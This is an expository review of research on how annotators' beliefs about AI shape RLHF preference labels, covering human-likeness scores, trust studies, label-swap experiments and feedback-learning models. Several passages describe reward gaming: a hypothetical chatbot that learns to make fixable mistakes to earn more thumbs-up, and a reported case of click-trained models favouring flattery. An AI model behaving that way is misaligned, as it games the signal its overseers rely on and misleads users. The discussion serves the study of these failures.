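$$\text{HumT}(s) = \log \frac{P(\text{He said } s) + P(\text{She said } s)}{P(\text{It said } s)}$$

GPT-2 learned from a lot of writing in which people speak, so it gives "Hello!" a much higher probability after "she said" than after "it said". The score for "Hello!" is therefore above 0, while a string of computer code scores below 0. The calculation uses only the first 300 characters, or about 50 words, so for a long response it mostly measures the opening, where greetings and pleasantries tend to be.

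The researchers checked the score by asking four students who knew the project to judge whether texts seemed to come from a human-like source. The students mostly agreed with each other, and the texts they called human-like had higher scores on average.

Cheng and colleagues then scored the preferred and rejected texts in five datasets. The preferred texts were less human-like in all of them.

| Dataset | Who chose, and between what | How much less human-like the preferred texts were |
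|---|---|---|
| PRISM | About 1,500 people from 75 countries, between model responses | 4% |
| LMSys | Visitors to Chatbot Arena, between model responses | 1% |
| HH-RLHF | Annotators working for Anthropic, between model responses | 1% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4, between model responses | 1% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Reddit users, by voting on comments that people wrote | 2% |

These differences are tiny. In PRISM, the average score was about 0.04 for preferred responses and 0.08 for rejected ones. If we start out thinking that a text is equally likely to come from a person or a thing, a score of 0.08 would raise the chance that it came from a person to 52%, and a score of 0.04 would raise it to 51%. The differences are statistically significant because the datasets are large.

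In PRISM, the preferred responses on religion, relationships and elections were 4% to 5% less human-like than the rejected ones. Greetings were an exception, with preferred responses 3% more human-like. People may prefer a friendly greeting to a mechanical one, but the difference for greetings wasn't significant, so it could be chance.

Of the five datasets in the table, only the first three record people's choices between model responses, so only those three can show how annotators react to a human-like machine. In the Reddit data, users voted on comments they assumed other people had written, and they also favoured the less human-like ones, by a wider margin than visitors to Chatbot Arena did. Knowing that a machine wrote the text did not cause that preference, and whatever did cause it could account for some or all of the preference in the other datasets.

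### What else changes with the tone

One likely reason people prefer less human-like texts is that these texts contain more of what the reader wanted. Analytical and complex language lowers a text's HumT score, so a detailed explanation tends to score as less human-like than a chatty one. In one pair from UltraFeedback, someone asked how to animate part of a web page when it comes into view. The rejected response expressed uncertainty about what the user meant and asked for more context, while the preferred one explained how to do it. A judge who had never thought about whether machines should sound human would probably have made the same choice.

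Human-like wording also overlaps with tentative wording. In the researchers' examples, "The capital of Malawi is Lilongwe" has a low human-like tone and "Maybe it's Lilongwe?" has a high one. They built a similar score for social status, which compares how likely a text is after verbs such as "proclaimed" and "demanded" with its likelihood after verbs such as "pleaded" and "asked". Among model responses, this status score had a correlation of −0.80 with HumT, so responses that sounded human also tended to sound deferential. Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study gave higher quality ratings to assertive responses. A preference for assertive writing would lead annotators to choose responses with lower HumT scores, even if they didn't mind a machine sounding human.

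Other pairs do seem to involve beliefs about the machine. When a visitor to Chatbot Arena asked "how old are you?", one model claimed to be 30 years old and another explained that it was an AI with no physical form. The visitor preferred the second answer. The first would have been fine if the visitor had thought they were chatting with a person. The visitor's belief was true, so it seems to have affected the preference without distorting it.

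Cheng and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, to sound less human, using 500 pairs in which the preferred response was also the less human-like one. They then picked 500 new prompts where the trained version sounded noticeably less human than the original, and asked three annotators to compare the two responses to each prompt. The majority preferred the trained version for 40% of the prompts and the original for 36%.

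That difference wasn't significant. If annotators had chosen at random on each of the roughly 380 prompts with a winner, a gap at least this large would have appeared about 30% of the time. The trained version also had an advantage, because it had learned from responses that people preferred for many different reasons. So this experiment gives little support to the idea that annotators dislike a human-like tone in itself, and none to the common assumption that they like it.

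The researchers trained another copy of the model on 500 randomly chosen pairs, and its responses also became less human-like than the original's. This suggests that ordinary preference labels can shift a model's tone even when the developer doesn't intend it and the annotators' reasons had little to do with tone.

### An AI that is sorry

Some annotators explained their choices between the two versions of Llama. Those who preferred the original found it "friendly", "personable" or "engaging". Others called it "too friendly". Those who preferred the less human-like version mostly gave one of two reasons.

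The first reason was that it contained more information in fewer words. They called it "less wordy" and "more to the point". People also complain about wordy emails from colleagues, so someone could give this reason without holding any belief about machines.

The second was that the original pretended to be something it wasn't. One annotator wrote, "I really don't like the AI implying that it's sorry," reasoning that AIs don't feel things. Another found it patronising when an AI pretends to care. These reasons depend on what the annotator believes about the model. Someone who thought a person had typed the apology would have no such objection, and someone who thought the model had feelings might find it considerate.

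People's explanations of their own choices aren't always accurate, though. The annotator who objected to the apology may have preferred the other response and found a reason afterwards. Researchers could test this by showing the same pair to two groups and telling one group that a person had written both responses. If the objection influenced the choice, the group that knows a machine wrote the responses should choose the one with the apology less often than the other group does.

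PRISM's participants reported how familiar they were with language models, and the preference for a less human-like tone didn't differ significantly with familiarity, race, gender or age. If the preference came mainly from knowing what these systems are, we might expect experienced users to show it more strongly, so the result weakly suggests that such beliefs don't matter much. But familiarity is a poor measure of any particular belief, since some people who talk to a chatbot every day think it has feelings and others are certain it doesn't.

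### Warmth, trust and pet names

Human-like wording makes an AI system seem more human, but recent experiments haven't clearly shown that it makes people trust the system more. If it did, annotators who couldn't check an answer might prefer the friendlier of two responses. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) compared eight designs for an AI adviser that combined a human or machine photo, name and writing style in different ways. Human-like writing did most to make the adviser seem human, although the design as a whole explained less than 2% of the variation in people's ratings. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) tested human-like chatbots in several countries. Participants found them more human, but their trust didn't rise significantly, either in what they reported or in how they behaved.

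Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, separately varied several traits that usually appear together in a friendly response. They had 115 people, mostly of student age, talk to a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0 and rate it on seven-point scales. For about half of them, the researchers instructed the chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of warmth and competence. For the rest, the instructions varied cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling).

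| Change from minimal to maximal | Effect on how human it seemed | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.3 points | +0.6 points |
| Competence | No significant effect | +2.3 points |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.4 points | +0.5 points |
| Affective empathy | +0.5 points | No significant effect |

Warmth increased trust only about a quarter as much as competence did, and participants trusted a very warm chatbot no more than a moderately warm one. When the chatbot said it shared the user's feelings, it seemed more human, but participants didn't trust it more. This fits with the annotator's dislike of the apology, although the participants didn't trust the chatbot less either.

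The large effect of competence may not carry over to preference labels. A chatbot instructed to be incompetent is presumably easy to spot, but the difference between a right answer and a plausible wrong one is often hard to see. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, people were only slightly better than chance at telling them apart. Annotators can still judge warmth when they can't judge competence, so even a small effect of warmth on trust might decide the label.

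In *COMPANIONSIM*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) found that some kinds of human-like behaviour reduce trust. They generated 2,240 conversations between a simulated user and a chatbot and had people rate them. In most of them, the chatbot showed companionship behaviour, such as validating the user's feelings, describing its own emotions or claiming a relationship. Among 628 Americans, these behaviours slightly lowered people's liking for the chatbot and their willingness to rely on it for information. In a second study, with 3,646 people in the United States, Britain, India and Nigeria, the behaviours also made the chatbot seem less human.

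In both studies, claims of a relationship with the user, as in "Well, my darling", lowered every rating, and claims about relationships with other people, as in "My sister and I were talking the other day", lowered trust. Many raters presumably distrusted a chatbot that mentioned a sister because they knew it couldn't have one. However, the American raters also liked and trusted the chatbot less when it truthfully pointed out that it was an AI, so raters don't simply reward a chatbot for being accurate about what it is.

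The two sets of results differ partly because general friendliness is different from calling someone "darling". The participants' role may also matter. Kadambi and colleagues' participants talked to the chatbot themselves, like users who rate their own conversations. Anthis and colleagues' participants read conversations presented as someone else's, as paid annotators often do. Affection can please the person who receives it but seem absurd to someone reading the conversation. If that is what happened, labels from users and paid annotators could push a model's tone in opposite directions.

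The choice of annotators could also matter. In the American study, ratings dropped among women and older participants, but not significantly among men or the younger half. PRISM showed no such differences, perhaps because its responses rarely contained anything as strong as a pet name.

None of these four studies asked people to choose between two responses, though trust and liking should affect such choices when the responses differ in tone.

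### The same text under a different label

In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) tested directly whether knowing that a machine wrote a text changes people's choices. They showed crowdworkers pairs of texts, one by a person and one by a language model. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels, and a third saw the labels "Human Generated" and "AI Generated" swapped. Every group saw the same texts, so any difference between the groups had to come from the labels.

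| Task | Chose the AI text, no labels | Chose it when the label was "AI Generated" | Chose it when the label was "Human Generated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing an encyclopedia article | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% |
| Summarising the news | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% |
| Arguing for an opinion | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% |

Without labels, the crowdworkers could barely tell which text came from a person, and they slightly preferred the AI's text. With labels, about two thirds chose whichever text they thought a person had written. For the group with swapped labels, this preference meets the definition of a distortion, because a false belief changed which text people chose.

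The Bradley–Terry formula gives a rough measure of what the label is worth. Let q be the advantage of the AI text in quality, and h the advantage of a human label over an AI one. With correct labels the AI text is ahead by q − h, and with swapped labels by q + h. For the rephrasing task, the percentages in the table convert to

$$q - h = \ln\frac{35.2}{64.8} = -0.61 \qquad\qquad q + h = \ln\frac{68.4}{31.6} = 0.77$$

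This makes q about 0.08 and h about 0.69. A person choosing between two equally good texts would then pick the one with the human label 67% of the time. The calculation also predicts that 52% of people would choose the AI text when there are no labels, and the actual figure was 51.2%. So for this task it is reasonable to assume that the label reduces the appeal of AI text by a fixed amount. The fit is worse for the news summaries, where the same calculation predicts 59% and the actual figure was 55%.

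These effects may be unusually large. The two texts were so similar that the labels were the most obvious difference between them, and some crowdworkers may have guessed that the study was about the labels and answered accordingly.

The effect was smaller in a study of literary style. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) had GPT-4 write its own versions of 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one story about a bus passenger in 99 ways. They asked 556 people which of the two versions better matched a given style, such as Cockney or science fiction. People chose the AI version 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% with swapped labels. Swapping the labels therefore raised the AI version's share by 13.7 percentage points. In Bradley–Terry terms, the human label raised a passage's score by about 0.28.

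Part of that may be respect for a famous author, since the human label named Queneau. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with plainer labels, but only on AI judges. The AI judges were more biased than the people. Across 13 models, the labels changed the share choosing the AI passage by 34.3 percentage points, and the effect was about as large with the plain labels. Replacing annotators with AI judges wouldn't remove this bias, although the bias could matter only where the judge has some sign of who wrote what.

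Lim and Schmälzle (2023), in *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages*, found a much smaller effect. They showed 142 young adults 30 short messages against vaping, half of them tweets by people and half written by a language model. Half the participants saw correct labels. The labels narrowed the AI messages' small lead in the ratings but didn't significantly change how people ranked the messages. Ranking 30 messages is tedious, and careless rankings could hide a small effect. In a follow-up, people instead picked the five best, and those with average attitudes towards AI chose fewer AI messages when they could see the labels.

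### Why the discount usually cancels

Zhu and colleagues suggest that this bias could affect RLHF, by training models to write what people take for human work. The mathematics makes that less likely than it sounds. An annotator comparing two responses from a chatbot knows that a machine wrote both. Let q(A) be how good response A would seem if a person had written it, and d(A) the discount the annotator applies because a machine did. Then

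$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[(q(A) - q(B)) - (d(A) - d(B))]}}$$

However large the discount is, it cancels if it is the same for both responses, like any other belief that affects both equally.

Discounting one response more than the other can change which label an annotator gives. Suppose a user writes that their dog has died. Response A is "I'm so sorry. I lost my own dog last year and I still miss him." Response B is "I'm so sorry. What was he like?" The values below are invented.

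| What the annotator believes | Response A | Response B | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person wrote both | 2.0 | 1.5 | 62% |
| A machine wrote both, and each loses 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 62% |
| A machine wrote both, and A loses a further 1.8 because the dog is made up | −0.5 | 0.8 | 21% |

In the last row, knowing that a machine wrote the text improves the label. The claim about the dog is false, and an annotator who forgot that a machine wrote it would reward it.

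The discount could instead be proportional, with each response losing, say, 6% of its value. The difference between the two responses would then also shrink by 6%. A difference of 1 would become 0.94, and the chance of picking the better response would fall from 73% to 72%. A proportional discount could never make the worse response the more likely choice.

Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023), in *Art-ificial Intelligence*, found early signs that the discount readers apply to machine-written text depends on its content. ChatGPT wrote all the texts in their experiments, but they told some participants that an author or a poet had written them. This made no significant difference to ratings of short stories. Poems lost between 0.2 and 0.3 points on a seven-point scale when participants knew that ChatGPT had written them, and poems in the first person seemed to lose more than nearly identical ones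 in the third person. This may be because "I regret" implies that the machine itself feels regret.

The evidence for that last difference is thin, because it was statistically significant only for how much people enjoyed the poem, not for their ratings of its quality or creativity. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports that experiment together with 15 later ones on creative writing by the same researchers, with 27,491 participants in all. Knowing that an AI had written or helped to write a text lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to a summary by Michigan's Ross School of Business. The researchers varied the point of view, the emotional tone and the form, and in some stories replaced the human characters with aliens, animals or robots. None of these changes consistently reduced the penalty, according to *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by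 artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026).

Believing that a machine wrote a story or poem seems to lower its rating by a fairly uniform amount, so most of the effect should cancel when an annotator compares two of them. The effect may vary more when a chatbot writes as itself. Readers don't expect the narrator of a story to be its author, but "I lost my own dog" in a reply to a grieving user is a claim about the chatbot. Dolan reports that the researchers' best explanation for the lower ratings was that people found the AI's writing less authentic, and an invented bereavement is plainly inauthentic. The low ratings for the chatbot with a sister are consistent with this explanation. But no experiment here changed people's beliefs about who wrote two chatbot responses and then compared the preference labels, so the size of the effect is unknown.

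An annotator who correctly believes that a model wrote a text can still give it a label that doesn't suit the user. Someone who asks for a wedding speech will read it out as their own, and the guests won't discount the line "I have never been so happy" because a model drafted it. An annotator who marks that line down because machines aren't happy is judging the speech for the wrong audience. Training on many such labels could make the model worse at writing in other people's voices.

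### Rules against claiming a body or feelings

Developers can write rules for these judgements instead of leaving them to each annotator. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind wrote rules for Sparrow, an experimental chatbot, and asked annotators to judge whether its responses broke them. Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) quote several in *Dehumanizing Machines*. The chatbot must not "pretend to have a body or be able to move in a body", claim to have feelings, opinions or religious beliefs, try to build a relationship with the user, or invent a life history with a family and a place of birth. Laboratories publish little about the instructions they give annotators, so it is hard to know how common such rules are now.

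A rule against claiming feelings can make labels depend less on each annotator's beliefs. Suppose one annotator thinks the model has feelings, another is sure it doesn't, and a third has never thought about it. Under the rule, all three should mark down "I felt so sad when I read your message." The labels then reflect the developer's view of the model rather than the annotators'.

A rule against human-like claims improves the preference data if the developer who wrote it is right about the model. A chatbot running on a server has no body and no sister, so a rule against claiming them corrects annotators who might otherwise find such claims charming. Claims to feelings are harder to judge, because there is no agreed way to find out whether a language model has any. If annotators consistently penalise these claims, training will teach the model not to make them, whether or not they are true.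 Its later denials would then be a result of the rule, not evidence about whether it has feelings.

A response can follow the rule against claiming feelings either by denying them ("As an AI, I don't have emotions") or by not mentioning them. An annotator who has just read instructions about feelings may see the denial as safer, and a reward model trained on such labels would learn to favour denials, even when users haven't asked about feelings. Users may not welcome that, since the American raters in Anthis and colleagues' study liked and trusted the chatbot less when it stressed that it was an AI.

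Annotators also have to interpret the rules, and their beliefs can again affect their judgments when they do. "I'm sorry your train was late" could be read as claiming a feeling or as good manners. Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues point out that "I'm sorry" conveys emotion, empathy and a sense of self. They asked 350 people to mark whatever seemed human-like in 700 real model responses, with two people reading each one. At least one reader found something human-like in about 80% of the responses. Readers marked signs of feelings or opinions in 46% and signs of physical action in only 18%.

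An instruction to penalise anything that sounds human would therefore apply to most of what a model writes, including ordinary politeness, and each annotator would have to decide how strictly to apply it. When Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky asked GPT-4o to make text less human-like but still natural, the results were often stilted or barely different from the original. A narrow rule against specific false claims, such as a model saying it ate lunch or grew up in Ohio, leaves annotators much less to interpret. But it doesn't cover "I'm sorry", so annotators who object to a machine apologising and those who find it polite will still give opposite labels.

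## Beliefs about how the model learns from feedback

Two annotators can agree about how good a response is and still give different feedback if one is grading the response and the other is trying to teach the model. A piano teacher may praise a six-year-old for a halting scale and criticise a conservatory student for the same one, even though she thinks they played it equally well. Likewise, an annotator who thinks a model is a beginner may approve of a mediocre answer because it is an improvement, while one who thinks the model is advanced may mark the same answer down.

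A teacher needs some idea, which may be wrong, of how good the learner is now and how much one piece of feedback will change it. Most of the evidence on this comes from people training virtual dogs with rewards and punishments. It shows directly that beliefs about a learner change the feedback people give, but they gave that feedback by setting a slider, not by choosing between two responses.

### The same step, praised and scolded

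In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. They told each worker that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed an example of its behavior. A bad dog walked straight across the green, an alright dog took a safe but roundabout route, and a good dog took the shortest safe route. After every step, the worker set a slider between −50 and 50, with labels for scolding, a mild electric shock, praise and treats.

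The researchers had fixed the dog's movements in advance. For two rounds it behaved as described, and in the third every dog took the roundabout route, so all the workers saw the same first step in that round. Workers with a bad dog gave that step 9.8 on average, those with an alright dog −18.3, and those with a good dog −10.8. Tiredness is a poor explanation for these differences, because all three groups had already trained for two rounds. It could, however, explain other researchers' earlier observation that trainers praise less as training goes on.

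But the workers weren't only comparing the step with the dog's usual behaviour. An alright dog that took its usual route had neither improved nor worsened, so they would have given it about zero if they were. Perhaps they also had the ideal route in mind, or had lost patience with a dog that ignored two rounds of feedback.

### How COACH reads feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), that treats feedback as a comparison with what the learner currently does. It uses the advantage function from the work on capability beliefs, but measures the advantage against the learner's present policy π, not perfect play or the policy an annotator expects after training:

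$$f \approx A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here f is the feedback. Suppose a learner has three possible actions, worth 0, 5 and 10. V is then the value of the action it usually takes.

| What the learner usually does | Feedback for the middling action | Feedback for the best action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worst action | +5 | +10 | 5 |
| The middling action | 0 | +5 | 5 |
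| The best action | −5 | 0 | 5 |

Teachers praise a middling action when the learner is a beginner and criticize it when the learner is an expert. They praise the best action less as the learner masters it, and eventually stop.

COACH puts this feedback straight into the rule that changes the policy:

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, f\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The symbol θ stands for the numbers that determine the policy, and η for the size of each step. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and zero leaves the policy unchanged. COACH doesn't need the separate component that many learning algorithms need to estimate how much better an action was than usual, because the person has already made that comparison. If the feedback equals the advantage, the algorithm provably converges to a policy that no small change would improve.

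The condition is hard to meet because trainers can only estimate the learner's policy from the behavior they see. If a trainer thinks the learner still takes the worst action when it has already mastered the best one, they will give +5 to a middling action because it looks like an improvement. This feedback is distorted, because the trainer would give −5 if they knew the action was a step backwards.

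An algorithm that takes feedback as a fixed measure of quality can go wrong when trainers adjust their feedback to the learner's skill. In the table, the best action gets 0 from someone teaching an expert, while the middling action gets +5 from someone teaching a beginner. A reward model fitted to a mixture of such ratings could score the middling action above the best one. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that an earlier algorithm, TAMER, can unlearn a good behaviour when trainers stop praising it.

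Preference labels avoid much of this. Both responses share the same V, so the last column of the table stays at 5 whatever the learner usually does. An annotator who grades on a curve should therefore pick the same response whether they think the model is a beginner or an expert, though their thumbs-up ratings would still depend on that belief.

### Feedback as a message

Reinforcement learning treats reward as a quantity to maximize. But people seem to use rewards mainly to send a message, such as "that was right", and the two uses can conflict.

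*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the conflict with a dog, Fido, whose owner wants him to follow a garden path to the house and stay out of the flowerbeds. The owner praises each step along the path and scolds each step into the flowerbeds. Fido learns the route if he treats this feedback as a message about where to walk, but if he wants as much praise as possible, he does better to walk most of the way, cut back through the flowerbeds, accept the scolding, and start again. Researchers call a loop like this a positive reward cycle.

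In their first experiment, 39 people gave feedback on single steps by 24 different dogs, on a scale from −1 to 1. The feedback for one such loop added up to +1.20 on average, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39 people. When asked, 92% of them said a dog would rather get two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing, so they weren't assuming that dogs don't care about praise. Seventeen people rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones, and another 17 rewarded any step that stayed on the path, even one leading away from the house. Only one person gave feedback suited to a dog that collects rewards.

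In the second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog that improved over eight simulated days. Their estimates of its ability closely followed its real ability (average correlation 0.93), and they gave smaller rewards for correct steps as it got better. On the last day, walking the loop still earned the dog +0.67 on average, though only 24 of the 37 people gave it a net reward.

Later experiments supported the same conclusion. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues had people teach real learning algorithms, some of which collected rewards and others of which interpreted them as signals. People were strongly biased towards sending signals. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well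 as a harmful one if the harmless one sends a message.

A chatbot could learn a similar loop. Suppose a user ignores small mistakes but gives a thumbs-up whenever the model fixes one, meaning "yes, that's the right correction". A model that gets the answer right at once receives one thumbs-up, while a model that makes three small mistakes and fixes each one receives three. If a developer trained the model to maximise the total over a conversation, it would learn to make mistakes it could fix. Scoring each response separately, as in the simplest form of RLHF, removes the incentive to make a mistake now for a thumbs-up later.

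### The student people seem to have in mind

In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to find out what kind of learner people imagine they are teaching. They reasoned that people would be best at teaching the learner most like the one they imagine.

Their virtual dogs lived on a row of four tiles beside a door, and people had to teach each dog to head for the door from every tile. Each dog started on the tile next to the door, so the teacher first had to lure it away and then teach it to go back. The dogs were simple learning programs that differed in how much weight they gave to future rewards and to the latest feedback. The researchers calculated that a perfect teacher would need about 11 steps on average, whichever program ran the dog.

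The 749 people in the analysis succeeded about half the time, their best result, when training a dog that ignored future rewards and gave 90% of the weight to the latest feedback. They succeeded less than a quarter of the time when the dog gave future rewards a lot of weight, and 26% to 27% of the time when it ignored future rewards but averaged all the feedback it had ever received for an action. Showing people in advance how their feedback would change the dog's preferences didn't significantly change their success rate, though it helped them finish slightly faster.

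Chuang and colleagues conclude that people assume a student is predictable and responds to feedback immediately. But the task may have favoured such a student anyway, because teachers had to undo their own first lesson, which is easier with a dog that quickly forgets old feedback. The proof that all the dogs are equally teachable also assumes that teachers can give rewards of any size, but the slider stopped at 1.

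A chatbot trained by RLHF is very unlike the student people may imagine. A developer pools each label with many others and may not use it until months later, to train a different version of the model. Someone who rates a response and sees no change may conclude that the model needs stronger feedback.

### When the learner wrongly expects a teacher

Some annotators grade and others teach, so a developer has to decide how to interpret their labels. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call a person literal if they just do the task, and pedagogic if they choose actions that will inform a learner. A literal robot assumes the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes the person is teaching. Milli and Dragan worked out which assumption is worse to make wrongly.

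In their example, a robot watches someone cross a park and must work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, but a teaching person always takes the grass, to show that it's allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and the person takes the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, now puts the chance that the grass is allowed at one third. A pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, puts it at zero, because a teacher would have taken the grass.

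If the person was teaching, the literal robot's conclusion is too weak but in the right direction, whereas if the person was just walking, the pedagogic robot has ruled out something that may well be true.

Milli and Dragan proved that the same imbalance holds in any task where the person and the robot share a goal. Let U(H, R) be how well a person H and a robot R do together. Then

$$U(H_{\text{teaching}}, R_{\text{literal}}) \;\ge\; U(H_{\text{literal}}, R_{\text{literal}}) \;\ge\; U(H_{\text{literal}}, R_{\text{pedagogic}})$$

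The left-hand inequality holds because a person who is teaching adapts to the literal robot, and so does at least as well with it as a literal person would. The right-hand one holds because the literal robot is by definition the best possible partner for a literal person. A literal robot therefore benefits from good teaching even though it doesn't interpret the person's actions as teaching, while a robot that does interpret them that way gets no such help from a literal person.

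They tested this on data from 60 people who had moved through small grids in which some colours of tile cost points. One group earned points only for their own moves, while the other also earned points from a learner who would watch them. As the theory predicts, a pedagogic robot paired with literal people worked out the costs less accurately than a literal robot paired with teaching people. More surprisingly, the literal robot did at least as well as the pedagogic one even when people were trying to teach. One reason may be that people teach unevenly, as the mathematical model of a teacher was the better fit for only 70% of those asked to teach. But in simulations this unevenness explained only part of the pedagogic robot's poor results.

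Ordinary RLHF is a literal learner, since it takes each label as a judgement of the two responses. The result gives developers some reason to keep it literal when they don't know which annotators are teaching. However, the evidence comes from demonstrations, not preference labels, and the left-hand inequality assumes that the teacher's efforts help the literal learner. An annotator who tries to teach but is wrong about how the model learns may do worse than one who simply grades, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

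### What users think happens to their feedback

Chatbot users can give feedback by correcting the model in words or by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. A correction becomes part of the conversation and can change the next reply. A click normally changes nothing in the conversation, and it affects a model's weights only if the developer later trains on it.

No published study seems to have asked users which of these effects they expect, but some of the interviews in *Feedback by Design* (2026), by Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, bear on the question. They interviewed 16 people, 11 of them experienced with chatbots on complex tasks, and identified four barriers to good feedback:

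- **Common ground.** The chatbot drifts away from the goal, and the user starts a new chat or does the job alone instead of correcting it.
- **Verifiability.** Checking the answer, or whether the chatbot took in a correction, costs too much effort, so the user settles for "a gut check".
- **Communication.** The chatbot rarely asks what the user meant, and the user can't put the fault into words.
- **Informativeness.** The chatbot does too much or too little, and the user replies with something as thin as "try again".

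Participants judged whether a correction had worked by looking at the next reply. One complained that the chatbot apologised and then repeated the same answer. Another said that after learning a task takes seven prompts, "I probably won't even try anymore." So they seem to have expected corrections to work within the conversation, which is reasonable. The interviews don't show whether they also expected the next conversation to be better. Some inexperienced participants hadn't known they could give feedback.

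These barriers mostly reduce the amount of feedback, and they do so unevenly. Users who give up and leave won't click thumbs-down, so the remaining feedback comes disproportionately from people who were satisfied or persistent. Sharma and colleagues cite a study of about a million ChatGPT conversations in which only around 4% contained any feedback.

Users also get little information about what a click does. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, and 76% had used the thumbs buttons. Among the 152 who had also written comments, the most common main reason for giving feedback was to contribute to AI development, so at least some users mean to teach the model. In this group, 47% neither agreed nor disagreed that the company had addressed the reason for their feedback, and only 11% had received any follow-up. The respondents were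 early users and not a representative sample.

Some users may ask the chatbot how it learns from feedback. *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?* (2025) asked four chatbots how user feedback affects their development, and all four gave examples of it changing their models. Gemini, for instance, replied that reports of misleading medical advice would trigger a review and lead to adjustments. A chatbot's answer is poor evidence of what its developer does, but it could easily persuade a user that each report gets individual attention.

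The belief that a model learns on the spot is false for most systems but true for some. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a small language model that learns from its users' reactions while in use. Another model first checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and its instructions exclude sarcasm, silence, reluctant acceptance, and thanks for the effort alone.

Users and developers can also disagree about what a click refers to. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on training chatbots in a live product, found that users often skip the thumbs-up when the model asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer instead. Models fitted to these clicks came to favour long answers over clarifying questions. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was flattering them or wishing them good night, so the clicks counted in favour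 of the flattery. Some users may have meant to rate the whole conversation, and others may have waited until they had what they came for. Because of such biases and a failed experiment, the team decided against using models fitted to clicks as a direct training target, and now uses them only for an extra score when ranking candidate responses.

### Voting to change the model

An annotator can also vote strategically, choosing whichever response they think will have the best effect on the model, even if it is the worse response. Suppose a model's answers usually run to 300 words, and an annotator thinks 100 would be ideal. They compare a 200-word answer with a 20-word answer that leaves out half of what the user needs. The longer answer is better, but an annotator who wants the model to write less may pick the shorter one, expecting that choice to move the model's usual length closer to 100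 words.

The reward model has no record that the annotator meant "shorter than usual". If most annotators favor the shorter response for this reason, the reward model will score 20-word answers above 200-word ones, and training can push the model's answers well below 100 words. This effect doesn't cancel out in a comparison, as grading on a curve does, because only one of the two responses has the quality the annotator wants to encourage.

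No experiment seems to have tested whether people choose between chatbot responses in this way. The nearest evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had 213 people respond to proposals for splitting $10, and told about half of them that their responses would train an AI they would meet in a later session. This group rejected more of the offers of $3 or less, but responded to fairer offers as the others did. In a second experiment, people who would never meet the AI they were training showed the same shift.

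So people change their choices when they know an AI will learn from them. However, participants received only 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting $3 could cost them at most 15 cents. People might give up less if more money were at stake.

The same team's later work suggests that people do this because they think it is right, without working out what training the AI will earn them. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), Treiman, Ho and Kool had people train an AI that would later respond to proposals. Accepting unfair offers was the profitable plan, because it paid money immediately and taught the AI to accept them too, but people still rejected them. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), by the same three researchers, reports that people who had trained an AI kept rejecting unfair offers in a later session, even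 after learning that their responses would no longer train anything.

### Paid annotators who never see the model change

A paid annotator who compares isolated pairs of responses is much like the people who judged single steps by 24 different dogs. The annotator has no history with the learner, so they can't reward it for improving or withdraw praise as it masters a task. If they think the model is a beginner, that should also affect their view of both responses to the same prompt equally. Beliefs about the learner's skill, which mattered so much in MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment, may therefore have little effect on preference labels.

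It could still affect other parts of their work. Some annotators score responses on a scale as well as comparing them. Someone who scores several versions of a model over a year may raise their standards as it improves, so an answer that earned 4 out of 5 in January might get 3 in December. A developer who pools the January and December scores would then underrate the newer answers, though comparisons within each pair would still be usable.

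Only some of the barriers that users face apply to paid annotators. Annotators can't abandon a drifting conversation, and they don't need to put into words what is wrong if their job is only to pick a response. But verifying an answer takes them as much effort as it takes anyone, and they have a quota to meet and less reason than users to care about the answer.

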